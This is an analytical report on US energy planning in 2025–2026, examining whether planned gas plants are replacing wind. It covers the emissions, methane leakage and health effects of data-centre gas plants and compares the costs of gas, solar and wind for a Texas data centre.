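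The payments can explain very little of the 33.9 percent fall. At the end of 2025, 97 percent of the offshore capacity in the EIA data was already under construction, and the leases that companies gave up were for projects at a much earlier stage. The trade group's offshore pipeline did fall below 10 GW after TotalEnergies gave up a 1.3 GW project that had won a contract in New Jersey.

### The Pentagon's halt on onshore wind

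In May 2026 the Defense Department stopped reviewing more than 150 onshore wind projects, totaling 30 GW. The department checks whether turbines would disrupt radar or require changes to flight paths, and the projects cannot go ahead without its approval.

This halt looks like the largest single obstacle to onshore wind, but much of its effect may not have reached the EIA list by August. The 30 GW of affected projects is more than all the onshore wind on the list in March, so many of them were not on it. Most developers of the listed projects had filed their annual forms before the halt, so the next filing, in early 2027, should show more of the effect.

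### Tariffs, equipment and grid connections

Tariffs have raised costs for clean power too. Taylor and Reolfi expect the administration's broad tariffs to affect clean projects disproportionately, and mention a ban on imported solar inverters, which convert a solar farm's output for the grid. In the summer of 2026 the government added tariffs on polysilicon, a material used in solar panels. S&P Global's *Natural Gas Gains Ground* (2026) reports that construction costs have risen for wind, solar, batteries and gas, and that the cost gap between gas and renewables has narrowed.

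Some of wind's disadvantages predate these policies. From 2017 to 2022, connecting a gas plant to the grid cost an average of $24 per kilowatt, compared with $253 for solar and $335 for offshore wind, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. For a 500 MW project, that is $12 million for gas and about $168 million for offshore wind. Gas plants can often be built where the grid is already strong, while an offshore wind farm needs a new connection to the shore.

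The slowdown in onshore wind construction also began well before 2025. Developers added 14.9 GW in 2020, and annual additions then fell every year, to 5.2 GW in 2024. Inside Climate News attributes the slowdown to regulation and public opinion, and calls the SunZia wind project an echo of a past boom.

### The administration's reasons and the industry's reply

The administration argues that wind and solar make the grid less reliable and cost too much. The White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, says a climate agenda drove energy policy for much of the past two decades and pushed the country toward less reliable sources. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called offshore wind expensive, unreliable, environmentally disruptive and dependent on subsidies. The Interior Department also cited national security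 in its agreement with TotalEnergies.

The industry replies that the policy is holding back supply when the country needs more power. JC Sandberg, the trade group's policy chief, said that "current policy instability" was hurting investor confidence and delaying projects (Chediak, 2026, *Nearly 60 gigawatts of U.S. clean power stalled, trade group finds*). Michelle Solomon of Energy Innovation told ABC News that offshore wind is reliable in winter, when it can soften spikes in fossil fuel prices.

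The administration has a point about reliability, since planners count on a much smaller share of a wind farm's capacity than of a gas plant's. That is a stronger reason to avoid relying on wind alone than to stop a wind farm that is 95 percent complete, because stopping it would take power from the grid without replacing it.

Erin Baker, an energy researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, says that offshore wind contracts push down electricity prices. Lower prices help customers but make gas plants harder to finance, as developers in Texas have found. So someone who thinks the grid needs more gas plants could accept Baker's claim and still worry about adding wind.

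### The position in late 2026

Wind had its best year since 2021. Storrow reports that wind farms generated 6 percent more electricity in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. SunZia, the country's largest renewable project, took 17 years to complete.

The courts had also removed several obstacles. In June, *Trump Administration Abandons Fight Against Wind Energy as Clean Energy Output Surges* (Azhar, 2026) reported that the administration had given up its fight after a string of defeats. The same month, a federal court overturned tax guidance that would have made the credits harder to get (Environmental Defense Fund, *Clean Power Maintains Strong Lead*, 2026). That ruling came less than a month before the July 4 deadline, probably too late to help many projects that had not yet prepared to build.

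Azhar's headline now looks too optimistic. In November, Trump repeated a pledge not to permit new wind projects, while supporting a permitting bill that Congress passed in early December. The bill could make it easier to build power lines from windy regions to large cities, but a consultant who spoke to Storrow expects it to do little for wind in the short term. Harrison Sholler, an analyst at BloombergNEF, says developers now choose sites that need no federal permits.

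There are some signs of new activity. Industrial Info Resources' *Wind Energy Inches Upward in U.S. Power-Generation Portfolio* counts more than $12 billion of wind projects due to start in the first quarter of 2027. Renewables developers told Allsup (2026), in *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market*, that the market was slowly starting to shift back in their favor.

### Whether gas is replacing wind

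The timing of the 44 percent rise in planned gas and the 34 percent fall in planned wind doesn't fit well with the idea that developers are swapping wind farms for gas plants. Planned gas jumped by 20.7 GW in the first quarter of 2026, when planned onshore wind was also rising. Planned wind fell after March, when gas plans were growing much more slowly.

The states planning fossil plants also largely differ from those losing planned wind capacity. Planned fossil plants are concentrated in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. SunZia's completion reduced planned wind capacity in New Mexico, and in 2025 Maryland, North Dakota and Idaho lost the largest shares of their planned clean capacity, mostly through wind cancellations. In the part of the Southeast without a regional grid operator, gas makes up 46 percent of the capacity waiting for a grid connection, according to S&P Global, and there are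 very few wind farms to replace. Federal support has helped gas there, including a $26.5 billion loan in February 2026 to utilities in Georgia and Alabama for new gas plants.

Texas is the best place to look for evidence that gas is replacing wind, because it leads the country in both wind and planned gas. No new wind farms began operating there in the first half of 2026, while 1.2 GW of gas turbines and engines did. Yet The Texas Tribune reports that wind projects in the state grid operator's queue grew by 87 percent, from 25.7 to 48 GW, over a period when gas projects grew even faster. Developers there have kept proposing wind, although projects in the queue are still far from construction.

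National figures for grid queues can wrongly suggest that gas projects are replacing renewable ones. Renewables' share of proposed capacity fell by about 7 percentage points to 83 percent, while proposed gas rose by nearly 68 percent in a year, according to S&P Global. Because gas grew, some of the fall in renewables' share would have happened even if no one had withdrawn a wind or solar project. Reforms meant to remove speculative projects have also shortened the renewable queues.

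Few companies have clearly switched from wind to gas power. TotalEnergies moved money from offshore wind to fossil fuels, though its agreement does not require it to build gas power plants. The Portuguese company EDP also gave up offshore leases for a refund, but Semafor's *Trump's unlikely clean power legacy* reports that EDP is spending $5.3 billion over three years on American renewables, mostly solar and batteries for technology companies. Meta, one of its customers, is buying power from a large EDP solar farm in Arkansas while Entergy builds gas plants for Meta in Louisiana. Meta seems to be adding gas to its renewable purchases rather than replacing them.

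Utilities' long-range plans are better evidence of a shift to gas. The energy research organization RMI finds that plans through 2035 include 226 GW of new wind and solar and 100 GW of new gas. The wind and solar total is 18 GW lower than in an earlier count, but because it combines the two, it doesn't show how much wind utilities replaced with gas. S&P Global's forecast suggests that the shift reduces batteries more than wind. Between two quarterly editions, S&P Global added 51 GW of combined-cycle gas plants by 2045 and removed 37 GW of batteries.

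Energy gives a better sense of scale than capacity. Taylor and colleagues use these capacity factors, which show how much a gigawatt of each type would generate in a year:

| Plant type | Capacity factor | Yearly output of 1 GW (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 58.4% | 5,120 |
| Onshore wind | 46.2% | 4,050 |
| Solar | 26.9% | 2,360 |
| Other gas plants | 19.8% | 1,730 |

A gigawatt of new onshore wind would generate about four-fifths as much electricity as a gigawatt of combined-cycle gas, and more than twice as much as a gigawatt of other gas plants. Existing American wind farms average closer to 35 percent of their maximum possible output, which would lower the wind figure to about 3,070 GWh a year.

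About three-quarters of the growth in planned gas in early 2026 was combined-cycle. With the same mix, the 18.6 GW increase in the October analysis would generate about 79 TWh a year. The roughly 5 GW of wind that left the list without opening would have generated 15 to 20 TWh a year. Even if gas replaced all of that wind, it would account for about a fifth to a quarter of the energy from the added gas plants. Most of the increase in gas plans must have other causes, such as data centers. Gas may still take a larger share of future growth from wind if developers propose few wind farms for the years after 2027.

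### The fossil share of new power in 2030

The Environmental Defense Fund's most widely repeated projection is that fossil plants could make up about 70 percent of the capacity entering service in 2030, up from 5 percent in 2024. EconoTimes reports that the share was also about 70 percent in 2010.

KJZZ's public radio report *Fossil fuels could account for 70% of new power* says this could happen "by 2030". The projection covers a single year, though a listener could easily take it to mean that fossil plants will provide most of the new capacity over the rest of the decade. Fossil plants are only about 30 percent of all the capacity now planned. UA.News reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission expects 123.6 GW of new renewable capacity by the end of August 2029, compared with 11.6 GW of fossil and nuclear capacity after retirements.

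The 70 percent fossil share is probably too high even for 2030. Developers need to order gas turbines years ahead, but they can propose a solar farm or battery in 2027 and still open it in 2030. If the list for 2030 has 20 GW of fossil plants and 8.6 GW of everything else, the fossil share is 70 percent. If developers later add 10 GW of solar and batteries, the share falls to 52 percent. It would fall further if late turbines delayed some gas plants past 2030.

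Agreements to buy clean power fell by 36 percent in 2025, which Chediak says could mean developers build less clean capacity from 2028 to 2030. Agreements recovered somewhat in early 2026, when buyers signed for 10.4 GW, a first-quarter record, including large deals from Google and the utility Xcel Energy.

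## Calculating emissions and health effects

A gas plant's yearly carbon dioxide emissions are the product of four numbers:

emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh)

Suppose all 60.4 GW in the October analysis were combined-cycle plants that ran at a 60 percent capacity factor and emitted 0.4 tonnes per MWh. They would emit 60,400 × 8,760 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 127 million tonnes a year. Fortune puts the emissions of the whole American power industry at about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, so this would be almost 9 percent of the total. (A tonne is 1,000 kilograms. Some American sources use short tons, which are about 9 percent lighter.)

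The 127 million tonnes is a high estimate for 2030, because some of the planned plants are peakers and some won't open in time. It leaves out methane leaks and doesn't subtract emissions from any older plants that the new ones would replace.

### Where the inputs come from

EIA's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour when generating electricity* explains the method behind the 0.4, which is to multiply the carbon dioxide the fuel releases per unit of heat by the plant's heat rate, the heat it needs to make one kilowatt-hour. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu), according to EIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2012). American combined-cycle plants averaged 7,548 Btu per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*. Multiplying the two gives 0.88 pounds per kilowatt-hour,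 or 0.40 tonnes per MWh. Simple-cycle turbines averaged 10,999 Btu, which gives 0.58 tonnes per MWh.

A 60 percent capacity factor is also reasonable for combined-cycle plants. EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023) gives an average of 57 percent for 2022, and 64 percent for plants that opened from 2010 onward. The newer plants use less fuel per kilowatt-hour (6,960 Btu), so they emit about 0.37 tonnes per MWh. They also run more, which nearly cancels out the gain in efficiency, so a gigawatt of them still emits about 2.1 million tonnes a year.

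Peakers run far less than combined-cycle plants. EIA's *U.S. simple-cycle natural gas turbines operated at record highs in summer 2022* (2023) gives average capacity factors of 17 percent from June through August and around 10 percent in other months, or about 12 percent over the year. A gigawatt of peakers would therefore emit about 0.6 million tonnes a year, less than a third as much as a gigawatt of combined-cycle plants, even though peakers emit almost 50 percent more per MWh.

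### Emissions from a partly built list

If three-quarters of the October list is combined-cycle, like the gas capacity added in early 2026, and the rest is peakers, the list would emit about 105 million tonnes a year instead of 127 million. Applying the same mix to the amount likely to be running by the end of 2030 gives lower figures:

| New gas capacity running | Emissions per year (million tonnes) |
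|---|---|
| 60.4 GW, all combined-cycle | 127 |
| 60.4 GW, a quarter of it peakers | 105 |
| 45 GW, a quarter of it peakers | 78 |
| 43 GW, a quarter of it peakers | 74 |
| 30 GW, a quarter of it peakers | 52 |

So roughly 50 to 80 million tonnes a year is a better guess for 2030 than 127 million. That range is about 3 to 5 percent of the power industry's 2025 emissions.

Federal rules could reduce total emissions further. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market research group, says rules still in force limit new combined-cycle plants to an annual capacity factor of 40 percent. Under that limit, the full list of plants, with a quarter of it peakers, would emit about 73 million tonnes instead of 105 million. The limit may not last, though. Latitude Media (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already proposed repealing the 2024 federal emissions rules for gas plants when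 executives of electric cooperatives called for their repeal in August.

### Methane leaks

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes before it reaches a power plant. WHYY's *In a reversal, plans for U.S. natural gas power grow* mentions wellheads and pipelines as sources of these leaks, and notes that methane is a more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane causes about 30 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, and about 80 times as much over 20 years.

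A widely used estimate of the methane leakage rate, 2.3 percent of American gas production, comes from *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018).

Burning about 46 million tonnes of methane produces 127 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a 2.3 percent leakage rate, about 1.1 million tonnes more methane would escape on the way to the plants. Over a century, those leaks would cause as much warming as 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, adding about a quarter to the total. Over 20 years, they would cause as much as 87 million tonnes, adding about two-thirds.

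The leakage rate for a particular plant could be much higher or lower, because gas fields differ and some of the leaking methane comes from wells that mainly produce oil. Each percentage point of leakage adds about 14 million tonnes on the 100-year measure.

### Why published totals differ

Published emissions estimates for data center gas plants differ widely, even per gigawatt of capacity. The Environmental Integrity Project estimates 662 million tons a year for 143 GW, or 4.6 million tons per GW. AFP reports that Cleanview's 97 GW would emit over 200 million tons, or about 2.1 million per GW. A small part of the gap comes from units, since the first figure is in short tons and the second appears to be in metric tons, judging by AFP's comparison with car emissions. In metric tons, the Environmental Integrity Project's figure is about 4.2 million per GW.

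| Estimate | Capacity (GW) | Million tonnes a year | Million tonnes per GW | Running hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project | 143 | 600 | 4.2 | Permit maximum, or all year |
| Bloomberg, from Fortune, high case | 126 | 530 | 4.2 | All year |
| Bloomberg, from Fortune, main case | 126 | 318 | 2.5 | 60% of the maximum |
| Cleanview, from AFP | 97 | Over 200 | Over 2.1 | Not given |
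| October list, all combined-cycle | 60.4 | 127 | 2.1 | 60% of the maximum |

Most of the remaining difference comes from how many hours the plants are assumed to run. When Bloomberg's reporters assumed that the plants would run all year, they got the same emissions per gigawatt as the Environmental Integrity Project.

The Environmental Integrity Project used permit documents where it could find them. These give a plant's "potential to emit", a legal maximum that assumes the equipment runs as much as the permit allows. The group assumed that plants without permit applications would run all 8,760 hours of the year. It also assumed they would use simple-cycle turbines, at 0.66 short tons per MWh, unless the developer had publicly said otherwise. About 58 percent of the 662 million tons comes from projects that had not applied for a permit by the end of April 2026, so the total depends a good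 deal on these assumptions.

Both assumptions have some basis. Data centers need power day and night, and simple-cycle turbines are the most common type among recently permitted data center plants. But a data center rarely draws its full planned power, and developers often install spare generators so that one can fail without shutting the servers down. The 662 million tons is therefore best read as an upper limit for the plants on the group's list.

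Estimates of a single plant's emissions can differ widely. The Environmental Integrity Project estimates that the 9.2 GW gas plant planned in Pike County, Ohio, for a data center that OpenAI will lease would emit 53 million short tons (48 million tonnes) a year. At a 60 percent capacity factor, the plant would emit about 28 million tonnes a year with simple-cycle turbines, or about 19 million with combined-cycle units.

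Cleanview's figure is harder to check because AFP says only that it rests on "very conservative assumptions". Its average of 2.1 million tonnes per GW matches what combined-cycle plants would emit at a capacity factor of about 60 percent, or simple-cycle turbines at about 40 percent. AFP also says the plants would "easily top" 200 million tons, so that figure is closer to a minimum.

### The estimate of a 20 percent rise

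Bloomberg's August 2026 estimate covers 99 proposed gas plants for data centers. Fortune published it with the headline claim that such plants would raise US power emissions by 20 percent. That figure is the plants' estimated emissions of 318 million tonnes divided by the US power sector's 1,485 million tonnes in 2025. If the plants ran all year, they would raise the sector's emissions by about a third.

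The arithmetic is sound, but the assumed efficiency is a little high. Although the reporters used a typical simple-cycle generator, their total implies about 0.48 tonnes per MWh, below EIA's average of 0.58 for simple-cycle turbines. At EIA's average, the plants would emit about 387 million tonnes, a 26 percent rise.

The larger problem is the headline's "to boost", because the article says that developers probably won't build all of the plants. Cleanview's founder expects 20 to 25 percent of planned gas capacity nationwide to open. If developers built the same share of the capacity counted here, the rise would be 4 to 5 percent. The estimate also covers on-site plants, so it is not an estimate for the 60.4 GW.

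### What the new plants replace

All of these totals are gross emissions. The net effect of a plant on the climate depends on what would have happened without it. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant at a 60 percent capacity factor generates about 5.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and emits 2.1 million tonnes. In EIA's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*, coal plants emitted 2.31 pounds per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and gas plants 0.96 pounds, or about 1.05 and 0.44 tonnes per MWh. Using those averages, the net effect of the new plant would be:

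| What its power replaces | Emissions avoided (million tonnes a year) | Net change (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power | 5.5 | −3.4 |
| Power from existing gas plants | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Power from wind farms that were never built | 0 | +2.1 |
| Nothing, because it serves new demand | 0 | +2.1 |

If 38 percent of the plant's output replaced coal and the rest served new demand, the net change in emissions would be zero. Counting methane leaks from the gas supply, based on their warming effect over 100 years, raises that share to about 48 percent, or somewhat less if methane from coal mines is also counted.

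The net increase in emissions can also be close to zero in a mixed case. If half of the plant's output serves new demand, a fifth replaces coal and the rest replaces older gas, the plant would emit 2.1 million tonnes a year but raise total emissions by only about 0.3 million tonnes.

Recent evidence suggests that new gas plants are causing few coal plants to close. Coal generation rose by 13 percent in 2025, according to Frontier Group, and few coal plants retired. But a new gas plant can still reduce coal emissions if it makes a coal plant run fewer hours than it otherwise would have. Without the new gas plants, utilities facing the same demand would probably burn more coal.

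People can therefore disagree about the net effect because they are asking different questions. If the question is whether a utility should build a gas plant for a data center that is coming anyway, the calculation should subtract emissions from the coal and older gas generation the plant would replace. Estimating what the data center itself adds means comparing emissions with and without it, and nearly all the emissions from the plants that supply it then count as an addition.

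Comparisons with coal can mislead, as in the case of Homer City, Pennsylvania. The Environmental Integrity Project reports that the old coal plant there released 1.3 million tons of greenhouse gases in 2023, and that the developers say the new gas plant will release about half as much. But the group also lists the gas plant as able to emit 17.6 million tons a year. The developers' claim makes sense only if they meant emissions per MWh. The coal plant has already closed, so the new plant can't reduce the coal plant's emissions.

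Replacing wind with gas would raise national emissions less than one might expect. Combined-cycle plants would emit 6 to 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year if they supplied the 15 to 20 TWh a year that the wind farms dropped from the EIA list would have generated.

### The lock-in argument

A plant that reduces emissions in 2030 by replacing coal could increase them in 2045, if by then it is competing with solar farms and batteries. People who worry about lock-in think this is likely. Their argument needs four premises:

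1. Gas plants last for decades.
2. Once a plant exists, its owner has good reason to keep running it.
3. Over its life, the plant emits more than whatever would have met the demand without it.
4. Later rules or equipment, such as carbon capture, will not remove most of those emissions.

There is strong evidence that gas plants last for decades. Yes Energy, a power market data company, says gas units typically operate for 20 to 50 years. About half of American combined-cycle capacity dates from 2000 to 2006, and the EIA found that plants from the 2000s still had an average capacity factor of 55 percent in 2022.

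An owner's main reason to keep a gas plant running is that the construction money is already spent. Before construction, the plant has to compete with a solar farm on its full cost, including the cost of building it. Once it is built, the owner makes money in any hour when the price of power exceeds fuel and other running costs, so a new solar farm has to undercut those running costs alone to displace the plant. A regulated utility has a further reason to keep a plant open, because closing it early would mean asking customers to keep paying for a plant that no longer produces power.

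It is less certain how a gas plant's emissions compare with those of whatever would otherwise have met the demand. The plant is most likely to add emissions if it takes the place of wind or solar from the start. If it replaces coal first, the early savings could outweigh the later emissions. For example, leaving methane aside, a 1 GW plant that replaced only coal for ten years would save about 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It could then displace clean power for about 16 years before its emissions cancelled out that saving.

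The premise about future rules is a political judgment. A later administration could tighten the 2024 limits, which might require the owner to run the plant less or capture its carbon. The current administration is moving toward weaker limits.

### Running less or closing early

Defenders of new gas plants reply that building a plant doesn't commit anyone to running it at 60 percent of capacity forever. EIA's data partly support this. Combined-cycle plants from the 1990s had an average capacity factor of 35 percent in 2022, compared with 64 percent for the newest group.

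By a rough calculation, running less with age would cut a plant's lifetime emissions by about a quarter, which is a real reduction but not enough to defeat the argument. A 1 GW plant that ran at 64 percent of capacity for 40 years and emitted 0.4 tonnes per MWh would emit about 90 million tonnes in total. If it instead followed the pattern in EIA's data, running at 64 percent for 12 years, 55 percent for the next ten and 35 percent for the last 18, it would emit about 68 million tonnes. The pattern may also be a poor guide, because the older plants lost hours partly to newer, more efficient gas plants, so some of the emissions moved to those plants.

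Closing a plant early would cut emissions more. A plant that followed the same pattern but closed after 20 years would emit about 42 million tonnes. Particle News reports that Global Energy Monitor estimated lifetime emissions of 12.1 billion tonnes for the 252 GW in development in January 2026, or 48 million tonnes per GW. That figure is too low to be based on 40 years of heavy use. At the same rate, the 60.4 GW would emit about 2.9 billion tonnes.

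Whether a plant would close early depends on who pays for it and who else could use its power. Latitude Media asks what would happen to the Ohio plant if demand for its power disappeared. The federal government will own that plant, and $33.3 billion of Japanese money is helping to fund it. A remote off-grid plant would probably sit idle without its data center, but one with a good grid connection could sell its power to other customers and keep emitting.

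Lock-in is therefore a stronger argument against combined-cycle plants built by regulated utilities than against peakers or off-grid data center plants. Those combined-cycle plants are likely to be a large part of the October list. The off-grid plants may still do more damage in their first years, because many use less efficient machines and run for more hours.

### The source of the health figures

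The October analysis also cites estimates of about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2028. These come from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of the air pollution caused by running American data centers. The asthma figure counts cases of symptoms, so it does not mean that 600,000 people would develop asthma.

The researchers used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They estimated what share of the electricity in each of 14 grid regions goes to data centers. Then they reduced the emissions of every power plant in each region by that region's share, and used COBRA to estimate how much cleaner the air would be in each county. The model uses results from earlier health studies to convert the change in pollution into deaths and illnesses, and puts a dollar value on them.

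The researchers used permits in Virginia to estimate emissions from backup generators, which mostly burn diesel. They assumed that the generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, more than the 7 percent that Virginia's generators emitted in 2023, and applied the resulting rate to data centers in other states.

| Case | Data center electricity (TWh) | Deaths from backup generators | Deaths from power plants | Total deaths | Health cost |
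|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 32 | 401 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 54 | 650 | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 97 | 1,165 | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

The figure of 1,300 deaths is therefore the estimate for the high-growth case, with a range of 947 to 1,576. Newer forecasts suggest that 2028 will fall between the two cases. If data center use grew by the same percentage each year from 192 TWh in 2024 to the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect in 2030, it would reach about 430 TWh in 2028. The study's method would then give roughly 940 deaths.

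None of these deaths can be attributed to the 60.4 GW. The study divides them among all the plants in a region, including coal plants that have operated for decades. Several of the worst-affected counties in its 2023 results are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in Virginia. The study did not model new gas plants separately, and many of the plants on the October list will not have opened by 2028, so cancelling them all would not change the estimate of 1,300 deaths.

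Han and colleagues note other limits to the estimates. COBRA's projected emissions reflect federal and state rules as of May 2018, and the model is meant for broad screening, not for judging a single project. The researchers call the national effect modest. In the high-growth case, it equals about 3.5 percent of the health cost of burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings. The effect is also very uneven, and in 2023 the cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average.

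### Estimating the health effects of new gas plants

A proper estimate of the health effects of the 60.4 GW would require each plant's location, equipment and running hours. Carbon dioxide totals are a poor substitute because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, while the harm from soot depends on who lives downwind. Across the 14 grid regions, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between the health cost of using more electricity and the resulting carbon emissions.

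At the emission rates that the Environmental Integrity Project used, 60.4 GW of combined-cycle plants running at a 60 percent capacity factor would emit roughly 9,000 short tons of nitrogen oxides and 8,000 short tons of fine particles a year. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine particles can trigger heart attacks. This estimate assumes that every plant has working equipment to remove most of its nitrogen oxides, so plants without it would emit considerably more.

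Some communities have commissioned their own studies. In Tucker County, West Virginia, a residents' group opposes a 1.6 GW gas plant that would power a data center. Researchers working for the group used an EPA model to estimate that the plant's pollution could cause one or two deaths a year and up to $35 million in health costs. The group has an interest in the result. The county has only about 7,000 people, and although the pollution would travel well beyond it, the same plant near a large city could do much more harm.

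Local effects can be serious even when the national total is small. In Memphis, xAI removed about 20 gas turbines from its data center after the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue. The Environmental Integrity Project counts more than 560,000 people living within three miles of 67 proposed data center gas plants. Four of the 74 plants on its list would be in areas that already fail federal ozone standards.

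## Comparing gas with other ways to supply data centers

At 2026 prices, a new combined-cycle gas plant costs a Texas data center about as much as solar or wind with batteries, and a modest change in the gas price or tax treatment would change which is cheaper. Utilities and developers therefore often choose based on other factors, such as when the power would arrive, whether it would be available in a cold snap, and who would pay for the plant if the data center didn't need it. A data center that can cut its power use for a few hours a year is probably the quickest to connect.

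### Energy and capacity have different cheapest sources

A data center needs energy all year and enough available capacity when the grid is under strain. The consulting firm E3 (2026) finds that wind and solar are usually the cheapest new sources of energy, while either batteries or gas plants, depending on the year, are the cheapest new sources of capacity.

The investment bank Lazard estimates the levelized cost of each source, meaning the average price per megawatt-hour (MWh) that would cover building, financing and running a plant over its life. These figures come from Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) and leave out tax credits:

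| Source | Construction cost ($ per kW) | Levelized cost ($ per MWh) | Construction time (months) | Available capacity, Texas | Available capacity, PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 1,450–2,100 | 51–129 | 24 | 89% | 78% |
| Peaker | 1,100–1,650 | 144–276 | 24 | 89% | 63% |
| Solar | 1,250–1,850 | 40–98 | 12–18 | 17% | 12% |
| Onshore wind | 1,900–2,750 | 37–99 | 18 | 24% | 38% |
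| Four-hour battery | 1,080–1,460 | 210–292 | 12, with a solar farm | 93% | 55% |

The cost range for combined-cycle plants is wide mainly because Lazard assumes a capacity factor of 90 percent at the low end and 30 percent at the high end. Peakers look very expensive because they run for only 10 to 15 percent of the year, but utilities build them to be available rather than to produce cheap energy.

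EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns against ranking sources by levelized cost alone, because the value of power varies by hour and location. EIA's model adds substantial onshore wind in 2031 but almost no solar, although the two cost about the same per MWh.

### What a new gas plant costs

Lazard's construction costs for gas are probably too low for a plant a utility proposes today. Lazard also reports quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants due after 2028. *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026), from IEEFA, a research institute that favors moving away from fossil fuels, puts the newest proposals at $2,500 per kilowatt or more. Those estimates usually exclude the costs of financing and any new pipeline.

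Other sources also show gas plant costs rising. GridLab (2025), a nonprofit that advises on clean power, found costs of $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt for plants due in 2026 and 2027, compared with $2,000 for more recent projects. BloombergNEF's average rose from under $1,500 in 2023 to $2,157 in 2025, according to EnergyNow (2026).

The Institute for Energy Research replies that EIA's April 2025 outlook still put combined-cycle plants at $824 to $875 per kilowatt. But that range was a model input, while BloombergNEF's figure comes from utility filings. For gas plants opening by 2030, E3 now uses data on actual projects instead of engineering estimates. It expects prices to stay high for the rest of this decade, then gradually return to pre-2025 levels in the late 2030s.

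### A 1 GW data center in Texas

Suppose a grid-connected data center in Texas draws up to 1 GW and averages 80 percent of that, so it uses 7.0 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Its utility wants new plants that generate as much energy as the data center uses and add 1 GW of available capacity.

The gas option is a combined-cycle plant that costs $2,500 per kilowatt to build and burns gas priced at $3.45 per million Btu, as in Lazard's report. Planners count on 89 percent of a Texas gas plant's capacity, so the utility needs 1.12 GW, which would run at a capacity factor of 71 percent. Assuming lenders and investors need about 12 percent of the construction cost each year, roughly what Lazard's figures imply, capital costs $337 million a year. Fixed upkeep adds $20 million, and fuel and other running costs add $185 million. The total is $542 million a year, or $77 per MWh.

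With solar, the utility needs 3.64 GW of panels, because Texas solar farms have a capacity factor of about 22 percent. The panels cost $512 million a year at Lazard's regional figure of $73 per MWh without tax credits. Planners count on 17 percent of that solar capacity, or 0.62 GW. The utility can get the rest of the capacity it needs from 0.41 GW of four-hour batteries, which cost about $62 million a year after their tax credit. The total is $574 million a year, or $82 per MWh.

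The same method gives $84 for wind with batteries. Simple-cycle turbines, which most peakers use, would cost $81 if they ran all year, assuming their prices have risen as much as those of combined-cycle plants.

| Assumptions | Combined-cycle | Simple-cycle | Solar and batteries | Wind and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $77 | $81 | $82 | $84 |
| Gas at $4.50 per million Btu | $84 | $92 | $82 | $84 |
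| Gas plants at Lazard's midpoint construction costs | $63 | $70 | $82 | $84 |
| Solar and wind farms qualify for tax credits | $77 | $81 | $71 | $69 |
| Gas plants limited to a 40% capacity factor | $117 | $111 | $82 | $84 |
| Data center in PJM instead of Texas | $84 | $97 | $104 | $83 |

Solar with batteries becomes cheaper than combined-cycle gas power once the fuel costs more than about $4.15, which is within the range Lazard tests (up to $4.31). The tax credits also reverse the ranking, but only for solar and wind farms that met the deadlines in the 2025 tax law.

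The 40 percent limit in the federal emissions rule makes the largest difference, because under it the utility would need 2 GW of gas plants to generate the same energy. The limit also changes which source is cheapest in EIA's estimates. With the limit, electricity from a combined-cycle plant opening in 2031 costs $77.46 per MWh, compared with $58.33 for solar and $56.75 for onshore wind. Without it, the gas plant's electricity costs $55.51. The administration has proposed repealing the rule, so a utility has to guess which figure will apply.

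In PJM, wind is slightly ahead of gas. Planners there count on 38 percent of a wind farm's capacity, so the 2.67 GW of wind needed for energy also meets the capacity requirement without batteries.

Lazard's own method is less favorable to clean power. It gives $110 per MWh for wind and $135 for solar in Texas, including backup, mainly because it adds enough backup to make a project's full capacity available. In this example, all 3.64 GW of solar capacity would have to be available, although the data center needs only 1 GW.

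The example is also favorable to clean power in one respect, because it assumes the grid will take surplus solar power at midday and return it at night. Prices are often lower at midday than in the evening, so this exchange would cost money. As more wind and solar capacity is built in Texas, planners have also been counting on a smaller share of it.

Off-grid solar would cost much more. This data center would need about 11 gigawatt-hours of storage to run through a 14-hour winter night. At Lazard's prices of $270 to $365 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries alone would cost $3 to $4 billion, more than the whole gas plant, and they still wouldn't cover several cloudy days in a row.

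### Time to first power

Data centers are much quicker to build than most of the plants that supply them. According to S&P Global, a data center takes one to two years to permit and 12 to 14 months to construct, while a gas plant or an onshore wind farm takes around six years from planning to completion.

Lazard's 24 months for a gas plant covers only construction, and the wait for a turbine adds to that. The utility Xcel Energy told Colorado regulators that turbines take four to six years to arrive, according to Construction Owners' *New gas plants to raise energy bills, experts say*. BloombergNEF found that the time needed to bring a gas plant online grew 23 percent from 2023 to 2025 (Marshall, 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*).

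So gas is fast only for a developer that already has a turbine on order, or that can use engines and smaller turbines.

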